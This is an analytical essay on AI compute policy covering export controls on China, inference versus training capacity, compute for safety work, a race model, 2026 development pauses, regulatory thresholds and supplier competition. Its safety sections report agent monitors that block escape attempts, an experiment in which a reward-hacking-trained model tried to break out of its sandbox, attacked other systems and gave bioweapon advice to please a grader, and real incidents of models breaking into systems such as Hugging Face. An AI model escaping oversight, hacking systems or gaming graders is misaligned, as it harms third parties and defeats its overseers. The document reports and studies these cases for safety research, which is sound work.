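Heim argues that export controls are poor at stopping China from developing any particular model but good at limiting how widely it can use its models. He compares computing power to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it can't make many of them or try out many new designs. Similarly, a country with less compute can still train an excellent model by concentrating its compute on one training run, but this leaves less for everything else.

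For example, suppose that training a leading model takes 2 percent of the world's compute. By RAND's shares, after each country has trained one, the United States has 75 percent left for other uses and China has 10, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. If the training run takes 6 percent, the ratio rises to almost 12 to 1. China can match the model in both cases, but larger training runs leave it with less compute for inference.

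Heim argues that the number of AI workers a country can run matters more than who leads on benchmarks. If all of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents performed like GB200 racks running Kimi K2.6, they could keep about 7.7 million long-context agents generating text at once, or 290 million with short inputs. The United States could run six to ten times as many. China would still have enough compute for very large services, so Heim's argument is about relative economic strength more than an absolute shortage.

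Barath Harithas argues in the CSIS analysis that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match the Americans, not how national totals compare. He thinks China can already build clusters of 100,000 chips and could reach several hundred thousand, but would struggle if a single model needed millions. His argument applies best to a race to train the first system with some decisive ability, while Heim's applies better when many developers have similar models and compete to put them to use.

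### Does Chinese efficiency cancel out the hardware gap?

Somala argued in early 2025 that the United States should ban exports of the H20 chip to China because reasoning models, agents and automated research were making inference a source of progress. He also argued that older chips stay useful for inference long after they are obsolete for training, so a ban takes longer to have an effect and should start early. China had many idle chips in scattered clusters from its 2023 rush to build models, and these were also better suited to inference than to training.

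He then made a striking calculation. Even if controls left China with 15 times less hardware, a 30-fold advantage in efficiency would let it run twice as much inference as the United States:

China's inference relative to America's = efficiency advantage ÷ hardware disadvantage = 30 ÷ 15 = 2

The figure of 30 appears to come from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, which cost about 27 times as much to use. But prices include profit, and other American models may have been cheaper to run than o1. The table keeps Somala's 15-fold hardware gap and varies the efficiency advantage.

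| Assumption | Efficiency advantage | China's inference relative to America's |
|---|---|---|
| Somala's figure | 30 | 2.0 |
| Prices of R1 and o1 equal their costs | 27 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI charges five times its costs, DeepSeek charges exactly its costs | 5.4 | 0.36 |
| American developers adopt the same methods | 1 | 0.07 |

The third row uses roughly the ratio of revenue to serving costs that Anthropic reached in 2026. That ratio may not fit OpenAI in early 2025, but the row shows how quickly the result changes.

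A 30-fold Chinese lead in software efficiency is also implausible. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency triples each year, so China would have to be about three years ahead, at a time when its models were less capable.

Such a lead would be hard to keep, because DeepSeek publishes its models and many of its methods. American developers can also use its multi-head latent attention, for example, which shrinks the cache of a conversation by over 90 percent. Somala points out that with a smaller cache, short and medium-length tasks depend more on processor speed, which favours the newest American chips. He also warns that Chinese developers could keep future methods secret, which would make an advantage last longer.

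Chinese models remain much cheaper. Wing reports that DeepSeek charges about one-twelfth as much for V4 Pro as OpenAI does for GPT-5.5. Because American developers have had nearly two years to copy DeepSeek's earlier methods, most of the remaining difference probably comes from lower profit margins and smaller models. An American company could match these advantages by cutting its prices or serving a smaller model.

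Somala's argument for restricting the H20 doesn't depend on this calculation. A million H20s could add as much memory bandwidth as Chinese companies' entire stock of chips would have if that stock were counted by processor speed alone. His expectations for Huawei have held up less well. He described its rising production as a significant expansion in 2025, but in his later estimate for Epoch AI, Huawei falls further behind Nvidia.

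### The case for selling inference chips

Leicht's *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* sets out the best argument he can find for allowing the exports, without fully endorsing it. He says the original controls signalled to China that the United States wanted to stop it from building the most advanced AI but not to hold back its economy, and that China accepted this well enough to centre its strategy on using AI throughout its economy. On this argument, restricting inference chips too would directly threaten that strategy, and China might respond with sabotage, new limits on rare materials, a state-run AI project or faster plans for Taiwan.

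Selling the H20 could also delay Chinese competition, because companies that can buy Nvidia's chips have less reason to adapt their models and software to Huawei's. Leicht thinks China will eventually make enough chips whatever the United States exports, so the sales would affect only a few years of inference, and he doesn't consider inference in those years especially valuable.

One strong argument against the sales, which Leicht gives, is that each H20 that serves users in China frees a Huawei chip for export, so the sales could help China build a competing product for other countries. Another objection is that if H20s take over serving users, the smuggled Nvidia chips that did this work can go back to training. Leicht acknowledges this, but he thinks a policy of limiting China's total compute would look to Beijing like an attempt to limit China's growth.

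Beijing has since weakened part of the case by discouraging companies from buying the H20 and keeping most H200s out. It evidently did not want to depend on American inference chips even when it could. The risk of retaliation is harder to judge. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures after the remote access rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), but didn't say what they would be.

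### Are Chinese developers short of inference?

The most detailed Chinese complaint concerns training. In the leaked transcript, Liang says he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and received 16,000. He expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek had also repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, according to Tom's Hardware. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's for inference. The Financial Times reported the same split elsewhere in China. If companies use their scarcest chips for training, a shortage of suitable training chips probably limits them more than a shortage of inference chips.

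Chinese companies have nevertheless tried to obtain far more chips that can do both jobs. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, almost matching the total number of H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent. The Commerce Department returned the applications without a decision. Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote access rule "sets everyone back in China", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*.

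Low prices don't prove that Chinese developers have spare capacity. When a developer releases its model's weights, other companies can offer the model too, so the developer can't raise its price much even if its own chips are fully used. A shortage would then show up as slow answers, usage limits or customers moving to other hosts. American developers rationed their services in the spring of 2026 despite owning or renting far more compute than Chinese developers, so limits at a Chinese company wouldn't by themselves prove that export controls had caused them.

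China's models trail American ones by about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours. The Institute for Progress estimates, as Heffernan reports, that the gap in training compute alone would produce a lag of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers make up about half of that lag by training on the answers of American models. This training helps developers catch up in ability, but they still need chips to run their models.

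### Less money and less need

Export controls don't explain the whole hardware gap. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American technology companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026 and the largest Chinese ones about $102 billion. The American figure is about 7.5 times the Chinese one, which is similar to the gap in total compute. China would therefore probably have much less inference capacity than the United States even if its companies could buy any chip they wanted. Some of the spending gap may itself result from the controls, since they limit which chips Chinese companies can buy.

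The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10 percent as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, while ChatGPT has more than twice as many a week. These figures are consistent with Heim's prediction of limited deployment, but also with a market in which customers pay less for AI and developers give their best models away.

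Chinese developers also need fewer chips of their own to reach users abroad, because foreign companies can download their models and run them on Nvidia chips that China cannot buy. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure helps these models spread. This weakens Heim's claim that a lack of compute limits China's influence overseas, although the host collects most of the money and decides whether to keep offering the model. Foreign hosting also does not help Chinese companies that need confidential services at home or thousands of agents for research.

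The controls have given those companies a strong reason to buy Chinese chips. As Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Regulators in Beijing also considered letting companies import H200s only if they invested in domestic chips. Huawei and its competitors can count on selling every chip they make, but the lack of memory still limits how many they can produce.

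### What would show which use the controls limit more?

Chip rental prices inside China would be good evidence of whether inference or training capacity is scarcer. The H20 is good at generating text but poor at training, while the older H800 can do both. H20 rents should therefore rise relative to H800 rents if inference capacity is scarcer, and fall if training capacity is. Reliable figures would need to separate legal chips from smuggled ones, since the risk of punishment also affects the price.

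The remote access rule may soon provide a test. ChinaTalk estimates that each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule blocks will delay the growth of its most useful clusters by a little over a month by the end of 2028. A rough calculation for total compute gives a similar result. The Institute for Progress expects China's total to grow from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in a year, so losing 24 percent of it would delay that growth by about five months.

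Existing providers have ninety days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences. Chinese companies that lose rented chips will then have to decide how to divide the cut between training and inference. The loss will have fallen mainly on inference if they keep releasing strong models on schedule but restrict their services or leave customers on smaller models, and mainly on training if their services keep growing but new models arrive later.

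## Does competition for compute and time leave less for safety?

Developers also have to decide how much scarce compute to devote to safety work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, monitoring what they do and studying why they misbehave. This work brings in no revenue directly, and it can delay the release of models that do. A developer under pressure from competitors could give it too few chips, too few people or too little time.

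### How much compute does safety work use?

Before releasing a model, developers have it attempt dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), they run these cyber evaluations many thousands of times. Even at that scale, the evaluations are cheap for them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's best-defended network cost $168. At that price, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million, less than 0.02 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

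Monitoring uses inference for as long as agents are working. In August 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to its test environments to check each action an agent is about to take. If the agent tries to escape from the environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its offline monitoring, which checks records afterwards, to most other internal work by its frontier agents. Before that, it had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

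Epoch AI's estimates for Kimi K2.6 allow a rough calculation of the compute that monitoring needs, which Anthropic's post doesn't give. Suppose an agent reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. A monitor of the same size that reads all 9,000 and gives a one-word verdict needs about three-quarters as much processor time as the agent. A monitor a tenth of the size would add only 7 or 8 percent. On the cautious estimate given earlier, Anthropic's 30,000 internal agents need 150 megawatts. Monitoring them all with equally large models would take a little over 110 megawatts more, about 2 percent of the capacity that Patel expects Anthropic to have by the end of 2026. Monitoring every customer's agents this way would take far more power.

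In the best-documented case, a shortage of reviewers limited safety work more than a shortage of compute did. Anthropic uses automated tools to look for flaws, such as rewards for cheating, in its reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and scoring rules on which it trains models. By spring 2026, it was producing new environments faster than it could vet them, because a person had to judge each one that the tools flagged. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training. More inference compute would have produced more warnings without adding people to check them.

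Safety research can use much more compute, because there is always another experiment to run. To see what cheating does to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other companies' systems. It also gave advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Several public models and the same model before this training misbehaved less. Another language model simulated the results of every action, so each test needed inference from two models. AI agents that design and run such experiments would also compete for chips with agents that work on the next model.

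Neither Anthropic's S-1 nor the press reports on OpenAI's 2024 spending list safety's share of compute separately, so they can't show whether competition has reduced that share.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how competition affects safety when several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

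A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning would be less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as:

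s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps the runner-up behind, which is Δ/e, capped at 1. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's lead (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, to 67 percent when every team knows the capability of all teams. With five teams, it rises from 80 to 83 percent. AI developers are closer to the case where every team knows, since their benchmark scores and estimates of their computing power are public.

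### Does a larger fleet make its owner more careful?

The model supports the claim that a large capacity advantage gives a developer time to be careful, provided that more chips give it a longer lead. A developer with k times its rival's compute can also devote a share of 1 − 1/k directly to safety and still have as much left for other work as its rival has in total. OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so it could have devoted that share, about a third of its compute, to safety.

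But a large fleet also raises the reward for winning. A developer with more chips can use a decisive ability on a larger scale if it gets there first, so its rivals have more to fear from losing, which in the model means higher enmity. If the lead doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 and enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent.

In the model, a secure leader also gains nothing by finishing earlier than it needs to. A real developer in that position still has a reason to rush, because it could start earning money and speeding up its research sooner. A capacity advantage therefore lets a developer be cautious without losing its lead, but whether it chooses to depends on what it expects to gain from each week saved.

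*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues against the idea that a lead lasts long enough to be useful. Abiri, a law professor, criticises governments that weaken safety rules to get ahead and assume they can deal with the risks later. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, despite America's large advantage in compute. Abiri attributes the narrowing gap to cheaper methods, openly published models and researchers who take their knowledge to new employers.

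Score gaps can also shrink because the leading models approach a test's maximum score. These figures stop in early 2025, and in the later estimate from 80,000 Hours, Chinese models still trailed by about six and a half months. This supports Abiri's view that leads last months, but it doesn't show that leads are disappearing.

Short leads weaken the case for sacrificing safety to get ahead, since the benefit won't last. They also leave a leader little time to be careful, and the smallest leads are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Abiri accepts that even a year's superiority might justify sacrificing safety if it brought decisive benefits, but argues that racing without safeguards makes countries less secure.

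### What developers stopped in 2026

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. A mistake in an outside company's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier that month. Both developers stopped some of their work, and Anthropic had already interrupted some of its own in the spring.

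| Developer and date | What stopped | For how long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to its production training environments | About a month | Staff tested and repaired existing environments |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Less than about a month | Both had resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Most had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed off |
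| OpenAI, August | Some training | About two weeks | Other training |
| Anthropic, from November | Initial training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January | Work on security and alignment |
| Anthropic, from November | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better | Sales of existing models |

During the spring freeze, safety and security work displaced product development at Anthropic, although the company was short of capacity and competing hard for customers. Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of its production environments for problems and reinstated them only after fixing them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer.

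Patel is the source for the length of OpenAI's pause. It was probably the same training pause that OpenAI itself reported after the attack on Hugging Face.

Anthropic's November delay is different because no incident prompted it. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying the company acted to hold itself to a higher security standard. Anthropic also moved more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security.

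Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Anthropic will extend its six-week delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. If better models and software cut costs to a third each year, the delay would be equivalent to losing about 12 percent of the company's chips. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

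### Can paused chips earn money?

A developer that postpones a training run still has to pay for the chips, but it may be able to use them to serve customers. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have needed 200 megawatts, Patel's upper figure for the first stage of training Mythos. If each megawatt earned $50 million a year, serving customers with that capacity for six weeks would bring in about $1.15 billion, or about $580 million at $25 million per megawatt. These figures are hypothetical and don't describe how Anthropic used its chips.

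The money could cover much of the cost of a short delay. If Anthropic lost a tenth of its third-quarter revenue to a better competing model, the loss would be about $770 million in six weeks. But Anthropic would need the 200 megawatts again in January, so it would have to turn away the extra customers or rent more chips.

A training pause therefore costs a developer less when it has unmet demand, as Anthropic said it did. Without unmet demand, the freed chips could run safety experiments but would earn nothing. A pause in releases is harder to offset, because the developer has to keep selling older models while its competitors improve theirs. Pausing evaluations frees little compute and may delay a release.

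### Anthropic's weaker promise

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for developing more powerful models. Security Careers Help's *Anthropic abandons core AI safety promise*, which relies on reporting by TIME, describes the change. The old policy required Anthropic to guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Under the new one, Anthropic promises to be more open about risks and to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts. It commits to delaying development only if it both considers itself the leader in AI and believes the risk of catastrophe is significant.

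This makes caution depend on having a lead, much as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A developer in second place would never have to stop under such a rule, and if two developers each believed the other was ahead, neither would think it had to stop.

Anthropic has since been more cautious than the rule requires. It postponed its next model in November, although any lead it had was short and no incident had forced it to act. But it chose the length of that delay itself, and customers and competitors can't rely on it to do the same again.

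### Amodei's proposal to slow down together

If every team in the race model became safer by the same amount, their order wouldn't change and a disaster would be less likely. Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument for coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote the essay in September because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over much of the internet.

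He proposed three steps:

- Outside evaluators work inside each developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, including China, while allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

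Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment research. He doesn't want them to stop training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes one option he suggests, a system of checkpoints. Once a model reached a certain level of ability, its developer would have to show that it had specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it.

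At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into principles for legislation. One directly restricts inference. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker, but exempts safety research. During those two weeks, it can use its newest model for safety work while older models are used to continue research on the next one.

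Waiting to use a new model would slow research moderately. With costs falling by two-thirds a year, using a model that is 90 days older is like losing about a quarter of the chips that run research agents. Using one that is 14 days older is like losing about 4 percent of them. The loss would be larger if only the new model could do the work. Either way, a developer could lose its whole lead if it waited 90 days and its competitors did not, which is why Amodei wants a law that binds competitors too.

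### Who rejects the proposal?

The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but the US and Chinese governments, which matter most, did not. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown and said "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given grounds for this suspicion, because he wants to keep restricting China's access to chips during negotiations.

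Some critics think Anthropic mainly wants to hold back its competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the auditors would come from a network of organisations close to the company. The startup founder Brivael Le Pogam objects that Amodei has no plan for keeping the regulators in check, and that large developers would write rules to keep others out. A company's self-interest doesn't make its proposal wrong, and Anthropic would have to wait too. But the objection is relevant to who should choose the evaluators.

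*AI as Normal Technology*, written before the proposal, argues more generally against drastic measures. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, leaving people and institutions time to adapt. It says governments should prepare society to withstand accidents and misuse, because restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence could increase inequality and other harms if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. The disagreement with Amodei is largely about speed. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving almost twice as fast supports his concern about research, but it doesn't show how quickly the rest of the economy will change.

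Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress take a middle position in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, a response to an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American AI developers. They want the United States to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. They warn that slower progress could delay new medicines and other benefits, so they favour preparations that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated.

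Others consider the proposal too weak. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei never explains why he believes developers can build such powerful AI safely. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead of China to be more cautious, and that the evaluators have not received the full access the companies promised. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further than any slowdown and permanently ban superintelligent AI.

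## Which laws and rules reach inference compute?

Amodei's waiting period would restrict how a developer runs a model it has already trained. The main AI laws instead apply to models based on the computing power used to train them, and have few provisions on the computing power used to run them.

### Why laws count training compute

For years, larger training runs fairly predictably produced more capable models. As Ord explains, lawmakers could therefore use training compute as a stand-in for capability and regulate a handful of models without burdening the rest of the industry. Before a training run starts, a developer also knows roughly how much compute it will take, but can only guess how heavily people will use the finished model.

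These laws measure compute in floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give the usual approximations. For a model that uses N weights for each token and trains on D tokens:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

operations to run the model ≈ 2 × N per token

Training therefore takes about three times as much work per token.

The EU AI Act classes models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk and places extra duties on them. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10^26, as does California's SB 53. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40 percent of their rated speed would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month. SB 53's strictest duties apply only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year. New York's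 RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, follows California's approach closely.

In both Europe and California, the compute count includes reinforcement learning. The compute a model uses to generate answers during training therefore counts towards the threshold, but the compute it uses to generate the same answers for a customer does not.

### What applies before a model's release

In Ord's reading, the EU Act's duties start only when a developer puts a model on the European market. If he is right, a developer could greatly improve its best model and use it internally for months without anyone outside the company knowing. The Act's preamble leaves some room to dispute this reading, because it exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

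California's law goes further by covering developers' internal use of their models. Developers above the revenue limit must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, such as a model evading oversight. They must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They have to publish a report on a particular model only when they release that model.

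Even these duties concern risk rather than the amount of inference compute. Anthropic could double the 30,000 agents on its main internal platform without crossing any threshold in SB 53, although it might have to revise its risk assessment.

### How far can heavy inference lift a small model?

Ord argues that inference scaling weakens training thresholds, because a developer can make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each answer. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations, far below both thresholds, uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10^27.

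The size of this effect is uncertain. Ord cites an estimate from Epoch AI that ten times the inference improves results as much as 3 to 10 times the training compute. At the low end, 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to 81 times the training, so the small model would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but just below the Californian one. At the high end, it would perform like a model trained with 10^28 operations. According to the same estimate, gains often stop after inference has increased by a few factors of ten, so some models would stop improving before they reached 10,000 times the inference.

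Cost also limits the effect. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 10,000 times as much inference compute costs $100. Few companies would pay that for every customer request, but someone with a handful of important tasks might. Ord thinks OpenAI's deep research tool, built on its o3 model, may well have outperformed a model trained with 10^26 operations while staying under that threshold itself.

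Fixed thresholds would become outdated even if nobody used more inference. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. After two years at those rates, a developer would need between a quarter and a thirty-sixth of the compute to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

A training-compute threshold can still be useful if it only selects models for closer examination. Ord doesn't want to abandon these thresholds, because the models with the most training compute also gain from extra inference and will probably remain the most capable.

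Once a model crosses a threshold, its examination has to allow for heavy inference. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice for the most capable models already requires developers to do this. Models solved some of AISI's hacking exercises only when AISI raised the token limit, so an examiner who stopped at the lower limit would have missed those abilities.

### What else could a law count?

Each alternative to a training threshold would catch some cases that the present laws miss, at the price of missing others.

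| What triggers the duty | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute adjusted for inference | Smaller models sold with long reasoning | Users who add more inference after release |
| Capability tests | Dangerous abilities, however the developer produced them | Abilities that need more tokens or better tools than the testers used |
| Company spending | The largest developers, including their unreleased models | Small groups using stolen or openly published models |
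| Size of internal deployment | Unreleased models doing large amounts of work | A few agents on a dangerous task |
| Identity of large cloud customers | Banned or hidden buyers of computing power | Companies with their own chips, and buyers who split their orders |

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that policy should consider training and inference together, because each affects how much of the other a developer needs. But simply adding the two amounts would not work well. An inference run of 50 million tokens on a model that uses 32 billion weights per token, as Kimi K2.6 does, takes about 3 × 10^18 operations. Adding this to a training run of 10^24 operations raises the total by only 0.0003 percent, even though the inference run may let the model do something new.

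Adding up all the inference a model ever does causes the opposite problem, because the law would cover popular models even if they were harmless. If the same model handled as much traffic as OpenAI's API did in March 2026, it would use 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. A workable combined measure would have to multiply training compute by an estimate of what heavy inference adds, and that estimate differs between tasks and models.

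Ord suggests a simpler version, in which the law covers models above 10^26 operations and also models above about 10^24 trained to use a lot of inference. He acknowledges that this would make the threshold less clear. Regulators would have to decide what counts as a lot, and most recent reasoning models might qualify.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly. According to Ord, EU regulators can already use capabilities to decide which models face the stricter duties, but California would have to change its law. But the tests come late, because nobody can test a model until it is at least partly trained.

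Ord also sees a case for regulating companies instead of individual models, since outsiders may not know which models a company is using internally. For example, a rule for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year would have covered Anthropic in 2026, whatever it trained or released, because it spent several times that amount. Spending is a better trigger than revenue for a developer that keeps its best model for research, because that model may bring in no money for months.

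Reports on internal deployments could then show what such a company is doing with its models. Ord thinks developers should have to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans to improve them. A government could also ask for the number of agents, the power they use and how much of the research they do without people. A spending limit combined with such reports looks more useful than a new compute formula for competition between leading developers, because only a few companies can run agents on that scale. This combination would not affect someone who rents a few chips to run a downloaded model.

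### Who is renting the chips?

The American remote access rule of November 2026 comes closest to a direct limit on inference. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued it, says the rule should stop buyers from evading export controls by renting chips in third countries. Enforcing the rule requires suppliers to know who the renters are.

According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a company that exports advanced chips to a foreign data centre is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. The records should show whether companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo own or control a customer, even indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. Requirements continue after delivery, so a data centre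 needs permission if it later starts renting installed chips to a covered customer above the limit.

The limit of about 758 H100s applies to a single data centre, or to several that share computing resources or workloads. It restricts large training runs more than inference, because a company could run separate groups of agents at 20 unconnected data centres. If the company stayed just below the limit at each, it would have about 15,000 H100s, enough for roughly 25,000 long-context agents at Epoch AI's rates for Kimi K2.6. In 2025, Ord predicted that inference would make customer checks less effective because many more suppliers can provide it.

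The rule also does not restrict most of the world's customers. A European or American company can rent any number of chips, and a developer with its own data centres has no cloud provider to check its identity. Identity checks show only who rents the chips, and finding out what runs on them requires technical methods.

### Can a supplier favour its own products?

Identity rules restrict who may buy inference. Competition law deals with suppliers that refuse to sell to a rival or give it worse service. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell access to their models to companies whose products compete with their own.

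Besanson and Celani (2026) argue in *The Inference Bottleneck* that such a supplier can weaken a rival without refusing to serve it or raising its prices. It can put the rival's requests further back in the queue, set lower usage limits, or keep the longest context and newest features for its own product. If an AI agent chooses a shop or program for a customer, the supplier can also steer that choice towards its own services. A half-second delay per call hardly matters in a chat, but it would add 100 seconds to the work of a coding agent that calls the model 200 times.

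The supplier may prefer to keep its rivals weak but still in business, because they continue to pay for inference and make its platform more attractive while some of their customers move to the supplier's own product. Outsiders would find this hard to notice because the published price stays the same.

Besanson and Celani would impose duties only on a supplier that meets three conditions. Other companies depend on its model and can't easily switch, it competes with those companies, and it can worsen their service without changing its price. Such a supplier would then have to:

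- give similar outside customers the same quality of service as its own products;
- keep records that auditors can use to see how its models choose between tools and services;
- offer similar buyers fair and equal terms, with a quick way to settle disputes.

Auditors could test the first duty by sending the same requests through the supplier's own product and a customer's account, then comparing the slowest response times and the share of requests refused. Besanson and Celani suggest investigating any gap of more than 15 percent that lasts a week. For example, the gap would be 20 percent if the slowest 5 percent of requests took at least 2 seconds in the supplier's product and at least 2.4 seconds through the customer's account.

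The duties are less effective on price. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than five times what it spent on serving users, so a rival that pays full price may pay several times what Anthropic spends to provide the same usage in its own product. Requiring equal terms for all outside buyers wouldn't remove that difference.

A supplier can often defend unequal service by pointing to a shortage. When Anthropic ran short of compute in the spring of 2026, it had to limit some use, and it gave priority to people using its own products and its API. A shortage explains why a supplier limits use, but it doesn't explain why rivals should bear more of the cuts than the supplier's own products. If the shortage is the real reason, the gap in service should shrink at night, when chips are idle. Besanson and Celani accept that some differences are innocent, since a supplier's product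 may run in the same building as the model, and they would have auditors allow for this.

Safety can also justify unequal service. A developer has good reason to give more freedom to a security company it has vetted than to an anonymous customer. This justification is more convincing when the developer writes down its criteria beforehand and applies them equally to rivals and partners.

These duties would fit European law better than American law. The EU's Digital Markets Act already imposes fairness duties on companies that control access to large digital markets, whereas US courts are reluctant to make a company deal with its competitors. A supplier that must share scarce capacity equally with rivals also gets less benefit from building more of it, a drawback the proposal barely covers.

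### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the Grok models, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November and would not provide new ones in the meantime. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners.

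OpenAI said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), Musk admitted that xAI had trained its own models on output from OpenAI's models. OpenAI also said it was accountable for how customers used its upcoming model, Astra.

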